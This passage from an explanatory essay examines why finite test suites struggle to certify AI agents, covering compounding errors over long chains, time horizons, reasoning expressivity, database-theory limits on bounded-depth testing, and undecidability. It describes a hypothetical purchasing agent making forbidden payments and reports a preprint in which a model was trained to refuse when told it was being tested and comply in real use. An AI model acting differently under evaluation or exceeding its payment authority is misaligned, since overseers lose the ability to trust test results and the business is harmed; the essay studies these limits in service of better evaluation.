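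They tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. A suite that tested only first turns would have missed this problem.

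To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history was fully correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below accuracy at turn 1, so the length of the conversation caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added errors to the history. They call this effect, in which a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely, self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy as conversations grew longer, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

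Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns may have reduced those turns' influence.

Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a chain, because until then the history is correct. It matters for systems that are supposed to keep working after a mistake, because a model that has just made one is more likely to make another. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in those runs was subjective.

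Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, compared errors made within a chain of steps with results on the same steps shown alone. In one part of their benchmark, ProofGrid, a model writes proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". At each step, the model states a formula and names the formulas it should follow from, and a program checks whether it does. The model can write a whole proof in one call, but the proof is still a chain because later steps build on earlier ones.

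In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". This is like concluding that Northfield is an approved supplier because either Northfield or somebody else is. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from each of 928 flawed proofs by nine leading models and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps. Every model rated its own errors below 2 on average, on a difficulty scale from 1 (trivial) to 5.

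Part of the difference may arise because the question prompts the model to look for a fault, while writing a proof does not. The cause matters little to someone relying on a suite of isolated items. GPT-5 answered all 160 questions correctly, which would normally put an upper limit of 1.9% on its failure rate for questions of that kind, but it made logical errors on about 4% of lines in its proofs. The limit can be valid for isolated questions without applying to lines in a proof.

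Dependence can also make chains more reliable than the formula predicts, because mistakes may cluster together. Gemini 3.1 Pro made logical errors on 2.5% of its proof lines and GPT-5.2 on 0.9%, but almost the same number of their proofs contained at least one such error, 61 for Gemini and 58 for GPT-5.2. Gemini wrote more lines and made about 17 errors per faulty proof, compared with two or three for GPT-5.2.

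The purchasing agent could benefit in the same way. Suppose it never errs on half its jobs, perhaps because the invoices have a familiar layout, and errs on 0.2% of calls in the other half. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but it completes 57% of 1,000-call jobs without a mistake, rather than 36.8%. So even an exact average error rate per call doesn't determine how often a chain succeeds.

### Catching mistakes

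The formula also treats every mistake as fatal. If the agent catches and undoes 90% of its mistakes before they do any harm, an error rate of 0.1% per call becomes an effective rate of 0.01%, and the agent completes a 1,000-call task about 90% of the time. To complete it 95% of the time, the agent would have to catch and undo about 95% of its mistakes.

A forbidden payment can't be undone, so recovery can help only with mistakes that come before the payment, such as a wrong entry in the notes.

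The 90% figure is only an illustration, and current evidence on recovery is mixed. Bengio and colleagues list "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the seemingly simple things that leading systems still struggled with in early 2026. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but it filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

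Hiding the older turns from the model worked better. But the running-sum task suits this method unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. A purchasing agent that could no longer see last week's messages might forget that a manager had refused a supplier.

The ProofGrid results suggest showing each step to a separate checker, since the models recognised all of the sampled errors when they saw them alone but did worse when they had to find an error in a longer text. In another ProofGrid task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou planted errors in 53 proofs produced by theorem-proving software and asked models to locate them. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 75% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 on 64%. An agent that errs on 0.1% of calls would complete 1,000 calls about 70% of the time if a checker caught 64% of its mistakes.

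A checker that is given only the notes and the payment order will miss a payment based on a wrong note, as a scorer for single responses would. It also needs the register, and somebody has to know in advance to include it.

### Time horizons

Many agent evaluations measure how long a task a model can complete, rather than how often it errs on a step. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 80% horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time.

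Sinha and colleagues connect horizons to accuracy on single steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps that it completes with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% horizon, from 69 steps to 138. A benchmark of single answers would show an improvement of only half a percentage point, which looks like a technology reaching its limits. METR found that the 50% horizon for software tasks had been doubling about every seven months, and the formula shows that smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step are enough to sustain such a trend.

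A 50% horizon is useful for tracking progress, but few companies would let an agent that succeeds half the time handle their payments. To estimate the horizon at a higher success rate, the evaluator needs to know how failures are spread over a task. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in any minute of the task. The success rate then halves each time the task grows by the length of the 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that METR's data roughly fit this pattern.

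If he is right, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of a little over five hours. Its 99% horizon is about 14 minutes, and its 99.9% horizon is 83 seconds.

The running-sum experiment gives one reason to doubt that the hazard is constant, since accuracy fell as the chain grew longer. With a rising hazard, the 99% horizon would be longer than 14 minutes, but success would drop faster on tasks longer than 16 hours. A falling hazard would have the opposite effect, and could arise if agents that misunderstand a task usually go wrong near the beginning. These possibilities are hard to tell apart using METR's data, which compare different tasks of different lengths. A ten-hour task may be harder throughout than a ten-minute task, as well as longer.

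The suite also has too few long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Any claim about what a model does over a week of work therefore depends on extrapolating beyond the data.

### Abilities that need intermediate steps

Chains of calls create more opportunities for mistakes, but they also let a model do things it can't do in a single call. This matters for suites where a low score is meant to be reassuring, because a model that fails every question about a dangerous task when it has to answer immediately might succeed if it can write out intermediate results.

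The theory concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a single pass through them produces one token. A longer input gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations that can build on each other in one pass stays the same. To do more in sequence, the model has to output a token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. One model call usually consists of many passes, so a call in which the model reasons before answering already contains a chain of passes that build on each other.

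In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much intermediate tokens add to what a transformer can compute by comparing transformers with standard classes of problems in computer science. The smallest class, TC⁰, contains problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, where each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of that length.

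| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most, problems that a computer can solve with working memory in proportion to log n |
| In proportion to n | Everything that a finite-state machine can recognise, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

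One problem that separates these cases is deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can solve it with about n² intermediate tokens, while one that answers immediately can't solve it for networks of every size. The company asks the same kind of reachability question about its agent.

The claim that immediate answers are not enough relies on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe. The positive results use a slightly idealised transformer and show only that some setting of its parameters would work, not that training will find it. The negative results concern inputs of unlimited length, so a real model may still solve every case small enough to fit in a benchmark. The overall picture has held up, though. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially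 all known results put transformers without intermediate tokens inside TC⁰, while those with unlimited intermediate tokens can simulate any computer program.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested what trained models lose without their intermediate steps. In one puzzle, the model gets a list of rearrangements, each drawn from a set of 60, and has to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole list. Small transformers that learned to write down the running result solved lists of every length tested. When the researchers erased this working before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. Transformers trained to answer immediately did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell sharply as the lists grew. An evaluator who tested those models only on short lists would have wrongly certified that they could solve the puzzle in general.

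He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of publicly available models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the problems require sequential work, because erasing the reasoning also removes any answer already written there, and nobody knows how well the best possible single pass could do.

The running-sum task shows how much a suite's rules about reasoning can change a result. When Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn and asked for an immediate answer, none of the models they tested could reliably handle more than six. With reasoning allowed, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words while getting the total right at least 80% of the time, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432. The models failed without reasoning even though a transformer can, in theory, add up a list of numbers in one pass. The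 researchers also tested matrix multiplication, which probably does require intermediate steps, and found that without reasoning the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

Most evaluators now let models reason before they answer, so the gap is smaller than it would be with immediate answers. But any limit on tokens or calls restricts what the suite can detect. An agent that saves notes to a file and reads them back can continue a computation beyond the longest output allowed in a test. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore evidence about what the model can do within the test's limits. To say more, an evaluator needs results at several limits to see whether the score keeps rising as the limits increase.

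### Predicting agents from single answers

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) found in *PACE* that benchmarks of single answers can reveal quite a lot about agents, even though chains behave so differently from single answers. They started with 44,238 items from 19 ordinary benchmarks, including planning puzzles, short programming problems and questions about images. They then tested whether 100 of these items could predict a model's score on each of four agent benchmarks. One of the four, GAIA, consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools, and the other three involve repairing or testing real software.

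The researchers had results for 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models. They set one model aside and used the other 13 to select the items. They chose some items because success on them correlated with the agent score, and others because those items also captured broad differences between models. They then fitted a regression, predicted the excluded model's agent score, and repeated the procedure for each of the 14.

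| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order of the models is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than random. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the error was 3.8 points and the method ranked 84% of pairs correctly, for less than 1% of the cost of running the agents. A developer choosing the more promising of two models could reasonably start with this method.

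The small errors are less impressive than they look, because the models probably had similar scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a rival method, lasso regression, had an average error of only 2.8 points even though it ranked the models poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The ranking figures are therefore more informative than the errors, but they are based on 14 models, and Song and colleagues give no error bars.

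The selected items also don't seem to be components of the agent tasks. SWE-bench Verified is text-only, but 63 of the 100 items chosen to predict it came from two collections of visual questions. Song and colleagues think these questions were useful because they separate the strongest models especially well. That makes them good predictors as long as models that are strong at visual questions also tend to be strong at the agent tasks. A developer could break this link by training a model heavily on only one of these skills, or on the 100 items. Song and colleagues warn about new kinds of model and deliberate gaming, and suggest replacing the items from time to time. All of their agent results came from one harness, so nobody knows yet whether the predictions would hold in another.

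The regression predicts an average score, but the company's rule applies to individual payments. Two agents that each complete 70% of their jobs would get the same score, even if one stops and asks a manager about the remaining 30% and the other pays Northfield.

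## The argument from database theory

The company's rule covers chains of every length, but its suite stops after 50 calls. Raising the limit to 500 or 5,000 would still leave longer chains untested. Database researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s while studying which questions a query language can express. They proved that a large and useful class of queries can find paths up to any chosen length, but can't determine whether a path exists at all, whatever its length. If the proof carries over to AI evaluation, no fixed suite with a call limit can certify the company's rule.

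### Paths of a chosen length

A relational database keeps its data in tables, which logicians call relations. The purchasing agent's step relation would be a table with two columns and one row for each pair of states (x, y) in the relation. Suppose somebody has filled in the whole table, so no single call is uncertain. The company then needs to know whether some sequence of rows leads from the start state to a forbidden one.

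A first-order query combines statements about rows using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, describes this logic as the core of SQL, the standard database language. Let s be the start state, let f be the forbidden state (assume for simplicity that there is only one), and let Step(x, y) mean that the table contains the row (x, y). The query for "f is reachable from s in at most three steps" is then:

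- Step(s, f), or
- there exists u such that Step(s, u) and Step(u, f), or
- there exist u and v such that Step(s, u) and Step(u, v) and Step(v, f).

Each extra step needs another line. "Reachable" with no limit would need infinitely many lines, and a query has to be finite.

That isn't yet a proof, because a cleverer query might get the answer another way. For example, a much shorter query can cover long paths by using midpoints. If every state counts as reaching itself in zero steps, then x reaches y within 2k steps exactly when there exists a state z such that x reaches z within k steps and z reaches y within k steps. So each additional nested quantifier ("there exists" or "for all") doubles the distance. Ten quantifiers cover 1,024 steps, and twenty cover more than a million. A proof has to show that no single query, with any mixture of "not" and "for all", covers every distance.

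Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1979 that relational algebra, a database language with the same power as first-order queries, can't express reachability. Ronald Fagin had shown a few years earlier that first-order logic can't express whether a network is connected, a closely related question. *Efficiency of Analysis of Transitive Relations* (Liu, Idogun and colleagues, 2026) treats the limit on reachability as common knowledge. Many modern proofs use locality, an idea that goes back to William Hanf and Haim Gaifman. Roughly, the answer to a first-order query depends only on which small neighbourhoods occur in the data and how often. The size of those neighbourhoods depends on the query and doesn't grow with the data.

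### Two agents with the same windows

An agent A might have two chains of 20 calls. One leads from the start state to a forbidden payment. The other begins in a state that the company never uses, perhaps one that a tester created by filling the notes file with old messages, and ends in a payment to an approved supplier. Agent B has the same states, but its chains swap their second halves. In B, the start state therefore leads to the approved payment and only the tester's state leads to the forbidden one, so B obeys the company's rule while A breaks it.

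An evaluator who inspects every window of five consecutive calls in both agents recognises the two beginnings and the two ends, but all the states in between look alike.

| Windows of five calls | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Begin at the start state | 1 | 1 |
| Begin at the tester's state | 1 | 1 |
| End at the forbidden payment | 1 | 1 |
| End at the approved payment | 1 | 1 |
| Contain none of these four states | 28 | 28 |

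The counts are identical, so any verdict based on them must be the same for both agents. An evaluator who certifies B on this evidence must also certify A. Windows of 19 calls would be no better, because a window needs 20 calls to contain both the start state and the forbidden payment. Windows of 20 would distinguish these two agents, but not a similar pair with chains of 40.

First-order queries can do more than count windows, so the full proof needs another tool, usually a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator. In each round, Spoiler picks a state in one agent and Duplicator picks a state in the other. Duplicator wins if the chosen states match at the end, meaning that a step joins two of them in A exactly when a step joins their partners in B, and the start, forbidden and other special states correspond. In *Logical GANs*, Mannucci (2025) states the theorem that two structures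 give the same answer to every first-order query with at most r nested quantifiers exactly when Duplicator can always win the r-round game.

Spoiler's best plan is to bisect the path. In A, one state lies ten steps after the start and ten steps before the forbidden payment. No state in B does both, so Duplicator's answer must be wrong on one side. Spoiler then bisects that side, and continues until the stretch containing the mismatch has shrunk from 20 steps to 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1, where the mismatch is visible. This takes five rounds, consistent with the doubling trick, by which five nested quantifiers cover 32 steps. But if the chains are long enough, Spoiler runs out of rounds first. Therefore, for every first-order query, there is a safe agent and an unsafe agent for which the query gives the same answer.

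### What recursion adds

Datalog is a database language that can express reachability. A Datalog program is a set of if-then rules, and the computer applies them to the data until nothing new follows. As Krötzsch, in *Modern Datalog*, explains, the order doesn't matter, because the process always ends after finitely many steps with the same set of facts. Two rules are enough for reachability:

```
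Reachable(x, y) :- Step(x, y).
Reachable(x, z) :- Step(x, y), Reachable(y, z).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the comma between conditions means "and". The second rule is recursive because it uses Reachable to derive more of Reachable.

For agent A, the first round gives 40 pairs of states, one for each call. The second round adds the 38 pairs that are two steps apart, the third adds 36, and so on. The twentieth round adds the last two pairs, one of which joins the start state to the forbidden payment. The next round adds nothing, so the program has reached what logicians call a fixed point, with 420 pairs in all. For agent B, the program also finds 420 pairs, but none of them joins the start state to the forbidden payment.

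The same two rules would work on chains of 40 calls or four million, because the data determine the number of rounds. Datalog cannot do this without recursion. *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog* (Krötzsch, 2016) gives the theorem that non-recursive programs can express only finite lists of patterns, like the three-line query above.

Recursion also takes fairly little computation if the table is small. The running time of a fixed Datalog program grows no faster than some power of the size of the data. A computer has to apply the recursive rule 380 times to find all the paths in agent A, according to Liu and colleagues' formulas. If the rule instead combined two Reachable facts, it would link the ends of the chains in six rounds rather than 20, but the computer would have to apply it 2,660 times. If every one of n states leads to every state, both versions need n³ applications.

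Finding a path is stronger evidence than failing to find one. Krötzsch points out in a lecture that whatever a plain Datalog program derives stays true when more facts are added. If the step table is incomplete but its rows are correct, adding the missing rows cannot remove a path to the forbidden payment, but it may reveal one that the program could not find before. To conclude that an agent is safe, the evaluator needs a table that isn't missing any relevant rows and an extra rule with "not", which the computer applies only after it has finished computing Reachable.

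Researchers who verify software have the same difficulty. Lev-Ami, Immerman and colleagues (2009), in *Simulating Reachability Using First-Order Logic*, note that proving that no path exists is hard, although proving that one exists is easy. No list of axioms that a computer could generate settles every such question. Lev-Ami and colleagues still verified several small programs with an ordinary first-order theorem prover, including part of a garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer uses. Their proofs relied on invariants, conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves.

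### From databases to benchmarks

No published paper seems to prove the whole transfer from databases to benchmark suites, so the argument has to be assembled from its parts. A suite's verdict depends only on runs within its call limit. If a first-order query can express how the suite reaches that verdict, then the suite gives the same verdict to some pair of systems like A and B, even though only one of them is safe, so its verdict on one of them is wrong.

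The argument needs five premises:

- The evaluator fixes the suite before seeing the system.
- The suite has a bounded depth, which means a limit on the length of its runs.
- The items don't name states individually, apart from a few such as the start state.
- The number of states has no fixed limit.
- Steps are exact, so a call either can or can't lead from x to y, and the test reports correctly which is the case.

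The theorem applies even to an evaluator who can check far more than a real suite does. A first-order query can cover every short run the system could make, because "for all" ranges over every state, while the company has 400 items. If the exhaustive check fails, a sample of those runs will fail too. A much simpler argument shows that 400 items can't cover 10^5000 possible inputs, but the theorem shows that even covering all of them wouldn't be enough if the runs stayed short. Averaging wouldn't help either, since A and B have equal numbers of every kind of window and therefore equal scores.

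### Testing the premises

The theorem shows only that each suite fails on some pair of systems, not that some system defeats every suite. Evaluators usually fix a benchmark before they see the systems it will test, and they may use it for years. But once A and B exist, an evaluator can run both from the start state for 20 calls.

*DATALOGBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the order matters. It tests whether language models can turn an English question into a Datalog program, and marks each program by running it on databases the model hasn't seen. The first test database for each task has a median of ten input rows. A shortest path through ten rows has at most ten steps, so a program that listed all path lengths up to ten would pass a reachability task of that size, though it would be wrong about longer paths. The benchmark also includes some much larger databases, but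 a long enough list would pass at any fixed size. Somebody who reads the program can see at once that it isn't recursive.

The tests are still useful. Li and colleagues deliberately damaged their reference programs, for instance by deleting a rule, and the test databases exposed 94.7% of 1,521 damaged versions. A fixed suite can be good at catching likely mistakes even if it cannot rule out every program that is wrong only on larger data.

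Bounded depth is also a realistic assumption, though agents don't inherently require it. The harness calls the model in a loop, which can express the same kind of repetition as a recursive rule, but the call limit removes this ability. If an agent has finitely many states and always responds to the same state in the same way, a harness without a limit could run it until a state repeats and then report every state the agent can reach from that start.

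The theorem no longer applies if the company knows how long chains can get. Suppose it wipes the agent's entire state after every 50 calls and restarts it from a known state. "Reachable" then means "reachable within 50 calls", which a first-order query can express. Checking this could still take too much computation. If each call could lead to ten states, there would be up to 10^50 chains to check. Datalog can avoid much of this work when many chains pass through the same states, because it works with pairs of states instead of listing every chain. The 50-call limit also holds only if the wipe is complete. If the notes file survives, 20 sessions of 50 calls form one chain of 1,000 calls.

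The premise about names looks false, because real test items use particular inboxes and invoices. An evaluator who can name the tenth state on A's path can test it with one call and see which way the chain continues. But a suite can name only a limited number of states. Suppose it names 400, anywhere on the two chains, and examines every window of 50 calls. Each named state can expose a swap at up to 100 positions, so together they cover at most 40,000, and the ends of the chains cover another 100. If the chains are 40,101 calls long, at least one position remains where a swap changes none of the windows. At 1,000 calls a month, a chain that long takes more than three years of uninterrupted work. The company's own items all begin with an empty notes file, so a much shorter chain would be enough to hide a swap from them.

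Real states also have content. An evaluator who opens the notes at call 300 can see that Northfield is wrongly listed as approved, which the theorem's anonymous states would not show. Sorting states into a fixed number of recognisable types doesn't change the result, because a long chain can repeat the types. Putting all the states in alphabetical order does break the locality proof, because the ordering relates every state to every other. First-order queries still can't express reachability in that case, but the proof is harder and comes from circuit complexity.

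If the queries can also count and do arithmetic on positions in the order, nobody has proved that they cannot express reachability. Such queries correspond to TC⁰, the class that bounds what transformers can compute without intermediate tokens, so the argument for benchmarks would then rest on the same conjecture that reachability lies outside TC⁰.

Every real system violates the premise of unlimited states, because computers have finite memory and a model reads a limited amount of text at once. If a system has at most N states, any state it can reach is reachable in fewer than N steps, so a first-order query can express reachability. For 10^5000 states, the doubling trick needs about 16,600 nested quantifiers, and evaluating the query directly would mean searching through 10^5000 states for each one. The premise is more reasonable for a suite that people want to keep using as systems grow,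 because an evaluator who sets a limit of 50 calls today doesn't know how many calls next year's agents will make.

The premise of exactness fits language models worst. A model usually gives almost every possible token some probability, so almost any output can occur unless the harness excludes unlikely tokens. If the harness doesn't exclude them and a payment tool has no checks of its own, the company knows without testing that a forbidden payment is possible in principle. It would have to ask how likely the payment is, which turns its rule into a rate claim.

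Suppose that agent A stays on the path to the forbidden payment with probability one half at each of the 20 calls, and otherwise finishes harmlessly. About one run in a million reaches the payment. An evaluator who runs whole chains needs roughly 3.1 million clean runs to show that the rate is lower than that. But an evaluator who can start the agent at any point on the path will see each dangerous step after a couple of attempts, and can multiply the 20 probabilities. Testing steps and combining the results can therefore take far fewer runs than testing whole chains, as long as somebody knows which states to test. Because the steps are random, however, a short test can miss a step that exists, so the evaluator's table is less reliable than the theorem assumes.

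The theorem therefore sets a strict limit on a suite that must certify systems of any size from short runs. For one finite system, complete information about its steps would settle the question, and the obstacle is the work of getting and using it. The company can't avoid that work by adding more 50-call items, which is the argument's most useful practical lesson.

### Querying neural networks

The closest published parallel, *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024), concerns the layers inside a neural network. It compares two languages for querying a trained network like a database. The paper studies feedforward networks, in which numbers pass from the inputs through layers of neurons to the outputs. Each neuron between the inputs and outputs adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero.

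Their black-box language refers only to F, the function that the network computes. It can still make statements about every possible input, because its quantifiers range over all real numbers. For example, the network is robust around an input a if the following holds:

for all x: if distance(x, a) < ε, then |F(x) − F(a)| < δ

In words, any input less than ε away from a gives an output that differs from the output for a by less than δ. The white-box language describes the network's neurons, connections and weights. It can add up numbers, but its quantifiers range only over neurons. A user can use it to ask which neurons contribute little to an output, which is impossible in the black-box language.

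"Black-box" describes how the user words the question. To answer the question, a computer first turns the network into a formula, which requires the weights. An evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs has no general way to check a statement about all x. A fixed suite of single responses corresponds to a very weak black-box query without quantifiers: F(a₁) is acceptable, F(a₂) is acceptable, and so on up to F(a₄₀₀).

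The expressive power of the white-box language depends on whether the user knows how many layers the network has. If the numbers of layers and inputs are fixed, the language can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, which includes many robustness questions. It can also express some queries that the black-box language can't, such as the integral of the network's function.

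If the depth is unknown, the white-box language can express almost nothing about behaviour. If a yes-or-no query gives the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function, as a test of behaviour should, then it gives the same answer for every network with the same numbers of inputs and outputs. The language can't even express how to calculate a network's output for a given input.

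Grohe explains the proof in terms of locality. The queries can add up weights, but they examine only small neighbourhoods of the network. Replacing a connection with a long chain of extra neurons that pass the signal on does not change what the network computes. If the chain is long enough, the neighbourhoods no longer contain the information that a query would need, and larger neighbourhoods only require a longer chain.

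Recursion removes this limit. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, add rules like those of Datalog. One rule calculates a neuron's value from the values of the neurons feeding into it. At first all the values are undefined, and the computer fills them in from the inputs onwards until nothing changes. The same rule works for a network of any depth.

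Some questions remain hard to compute. The sequel proves that deciding whether a network ever gives a nonzero output is NP-complete, even if the network has only one input. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of such a problem. The researchers define a restricted recursive language that a computer can always evaluate in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, that language can't express the question.

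These results support the part of the benchmark argument that concerns depth. Many questions can be expressed when the depth is known, but recursion is needed when it is unknown, and in both cases the calculation may require too much computation. However, the results are theorems about the layers of simple networks whose weights the evaluator can inspect, and nobody has extended them to chains of calls by a language model. A developer knows how many layers a model has before releasing it, but may not know how many calls an agent will make in two years of service.

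### Working out how many steps are enough

An evaluator could avoid the problem by finding out in advance how many steps matter. Some recursive programs do finish within a fixed number of rounds on every database. The company might flag suppliers for extra checks using these rules:

```
Flagged(x) :- Blacklisted(x).
Flagged(x) :- New(x), Flagged(y).
```

The first round flags all blacklisted suppliers. If it flags any, the second round flags every new supplier too. The third round can't add anything, however many suppliers there are. The company could replace the recursive rule with "flag a new supplier if any supplier is blacklisted" and always get the same result. Database researchers call such a program bounded. The reachability program isn't bounded, because a longer chain always needs more rounds.

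Haim Gaifman, Harry Mairson, Yehoshua Sagiv and Moshe Vardi proved in 1987 that boundedness is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly tell for every Datalog program whether it is bounded. *Modern Datalog* mentions that, similarly, no algorithm can always tell whether some of a program's rules are redundant. Like Rice's theorem about computer programs in general, these results rule out a method that works in every case, but people can still settle many individual cases, as with the flagging rules. The results also concern all possible databases. For one finite database, a computer can apply the rules until they produce no new facts and count the rounds.

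So even with a complete set of rules for how a system moves from state to state, an evaluator might be unable to find a call limit that is sufficient for all the situations in which people might use it. The theorem applies directly only to systems described in Datalog, as Spera does for AI systems built from several parts. The purchasing agent has no such description, because nobody can write out a language model's behaviour as a short list of rules. The company would do better to impose a limit, by wiping the agent's whole state after a set number of calls, than to look for one.

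## Limits that hold for every finite test

The database argument applies to suites that limit run length. Three broader results apply to finite tests of any length, and people often merge them into the single claim that testing can't prove safety. Underdetermination means that finite test results always fit more than one system. Undecidability means that no single method can judge the behaviour of every program. One-sidedness means that a search can prove that a failure exists but usually can't prove that none does.

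### Underdetermination

Suppose a system f passes every test in a finite set, and let x be any input outside that set. Let g be a system that gives the same outputs as f except on x, where it orders a payment to Northfield. Since f and g agree on every test, any rule that turns test results into a verdict must give both the same verdict. The proof needs only one untested input, so it holds for a suite of a million items as well as for one of 400.

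This argument applies to the company's own agent if the company knows only the agent's test results. It does not apply if the company has other information that rules out g, such as the bank's own check on payees. The argument also does not show that g is likely. If x is one of billions of inputs that are equally common in use, g fails so rarely that it would meet almost any claimed limit on failure rates.

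Santos-Grueiro (2026), in the preprint *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, extends the argument to systems that behave partly at random and may act differently when tested. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of interaction histories.
- The possible systems include some that respond to a signal correlated with testing, such as the wording of their instructions.
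- Two of the possible systems behave identically on the tested histories and differently on others.

No test confined to those histories can distinguish the two systems. At every step, the two systems have the same probability of giving any particular response, so they are equally likely to produce any given test record. Repeating the test any number of times doesn't help.

The assumption that such a pair exists already contains most of the conclusion. The proof never uses the assumption about signals, though that assumption suggests how such a pair could arise in practice. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as "not intended as a universal impossibility result".

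A simulation in the same preprint shows how large the difference can be. Two agents had to cross a grid with pools of lava. Guardrails always lined the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts representing real use. The first agent always avoided the lava, while the second took a shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Across 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In the layouts representing real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

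Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced a test and a "comply" label when they announced real use. With the original instructions, it chose the intended label on every new prompt. With reworded instructions, it chose the intended label in 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. An evaluator who tried the "real use" instructions would have found the switch immediately.

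The preprint's most practical result is a limit on how much a system's behaviour can change between testing and use. Let R record whether the system is in a test or in use, with both equally likely, and let Z be everything the system can observe. The probability of any given action then differs between the two by at most

√(2 × I(Z; R))

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information, a measure of how much Z reveals about R. In natural units, it is 0 if Z reveals nothing and 0.69 if Z gives the answer away. To guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points, an evaluator must keep it to 0.005. For a difference of at most 0.1 points, the maximum is 0.0000005. Showing that so little information leaks would be difficult, because Z includes the content of the test items themselves. But this limit does apply to one given system, and it gives evaluators a reason to make tests realistic.

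### Undecidability

A question about programs is decidable if a single procedure gives the right answer for every program in finite time. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no non-trivial property of program behaviour is decidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and behavioural if it depends only on what a program does. Having fewer than 100 lines is an easily checked property, but not a behavioural one. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of adding 1 to a number, which infinitely many programs do. No procedure can recognise exactly those programs.

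The proof starts with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a procedure D could always do this correctly. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own code. If D outputs yes, G runs forever, and if D outputs no, G stops. D is therefore wrong about what G does when given its own code, so D can't exist.

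Suppose a procedure could decide whether any given program ever pays an unapproved supplier. For any program M and input w, we could write a new program: "Run M on w without making payments, and if M stops, pay Northfield." The new program breaks the rule exactly when M stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property. A program that does nothing visible either has the property or lacks it, so we choose a program q for which the opposite is true and run q in place of the payment.

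Rice's theorem applies even if the evaluator can read all the code and take unlimited time. Underdetermination is different, because reading the code may settle what g would do on the untested input. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, a 2024 preprint, cautions that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out deciding particular cases. For any one program, either a procedure that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which.

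According to *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a preprint on AI governance, the theorem applies to AI only when the programs come from a language that can express any computation and the rule is a non-trivial one about their behaviour.

### One-sided search

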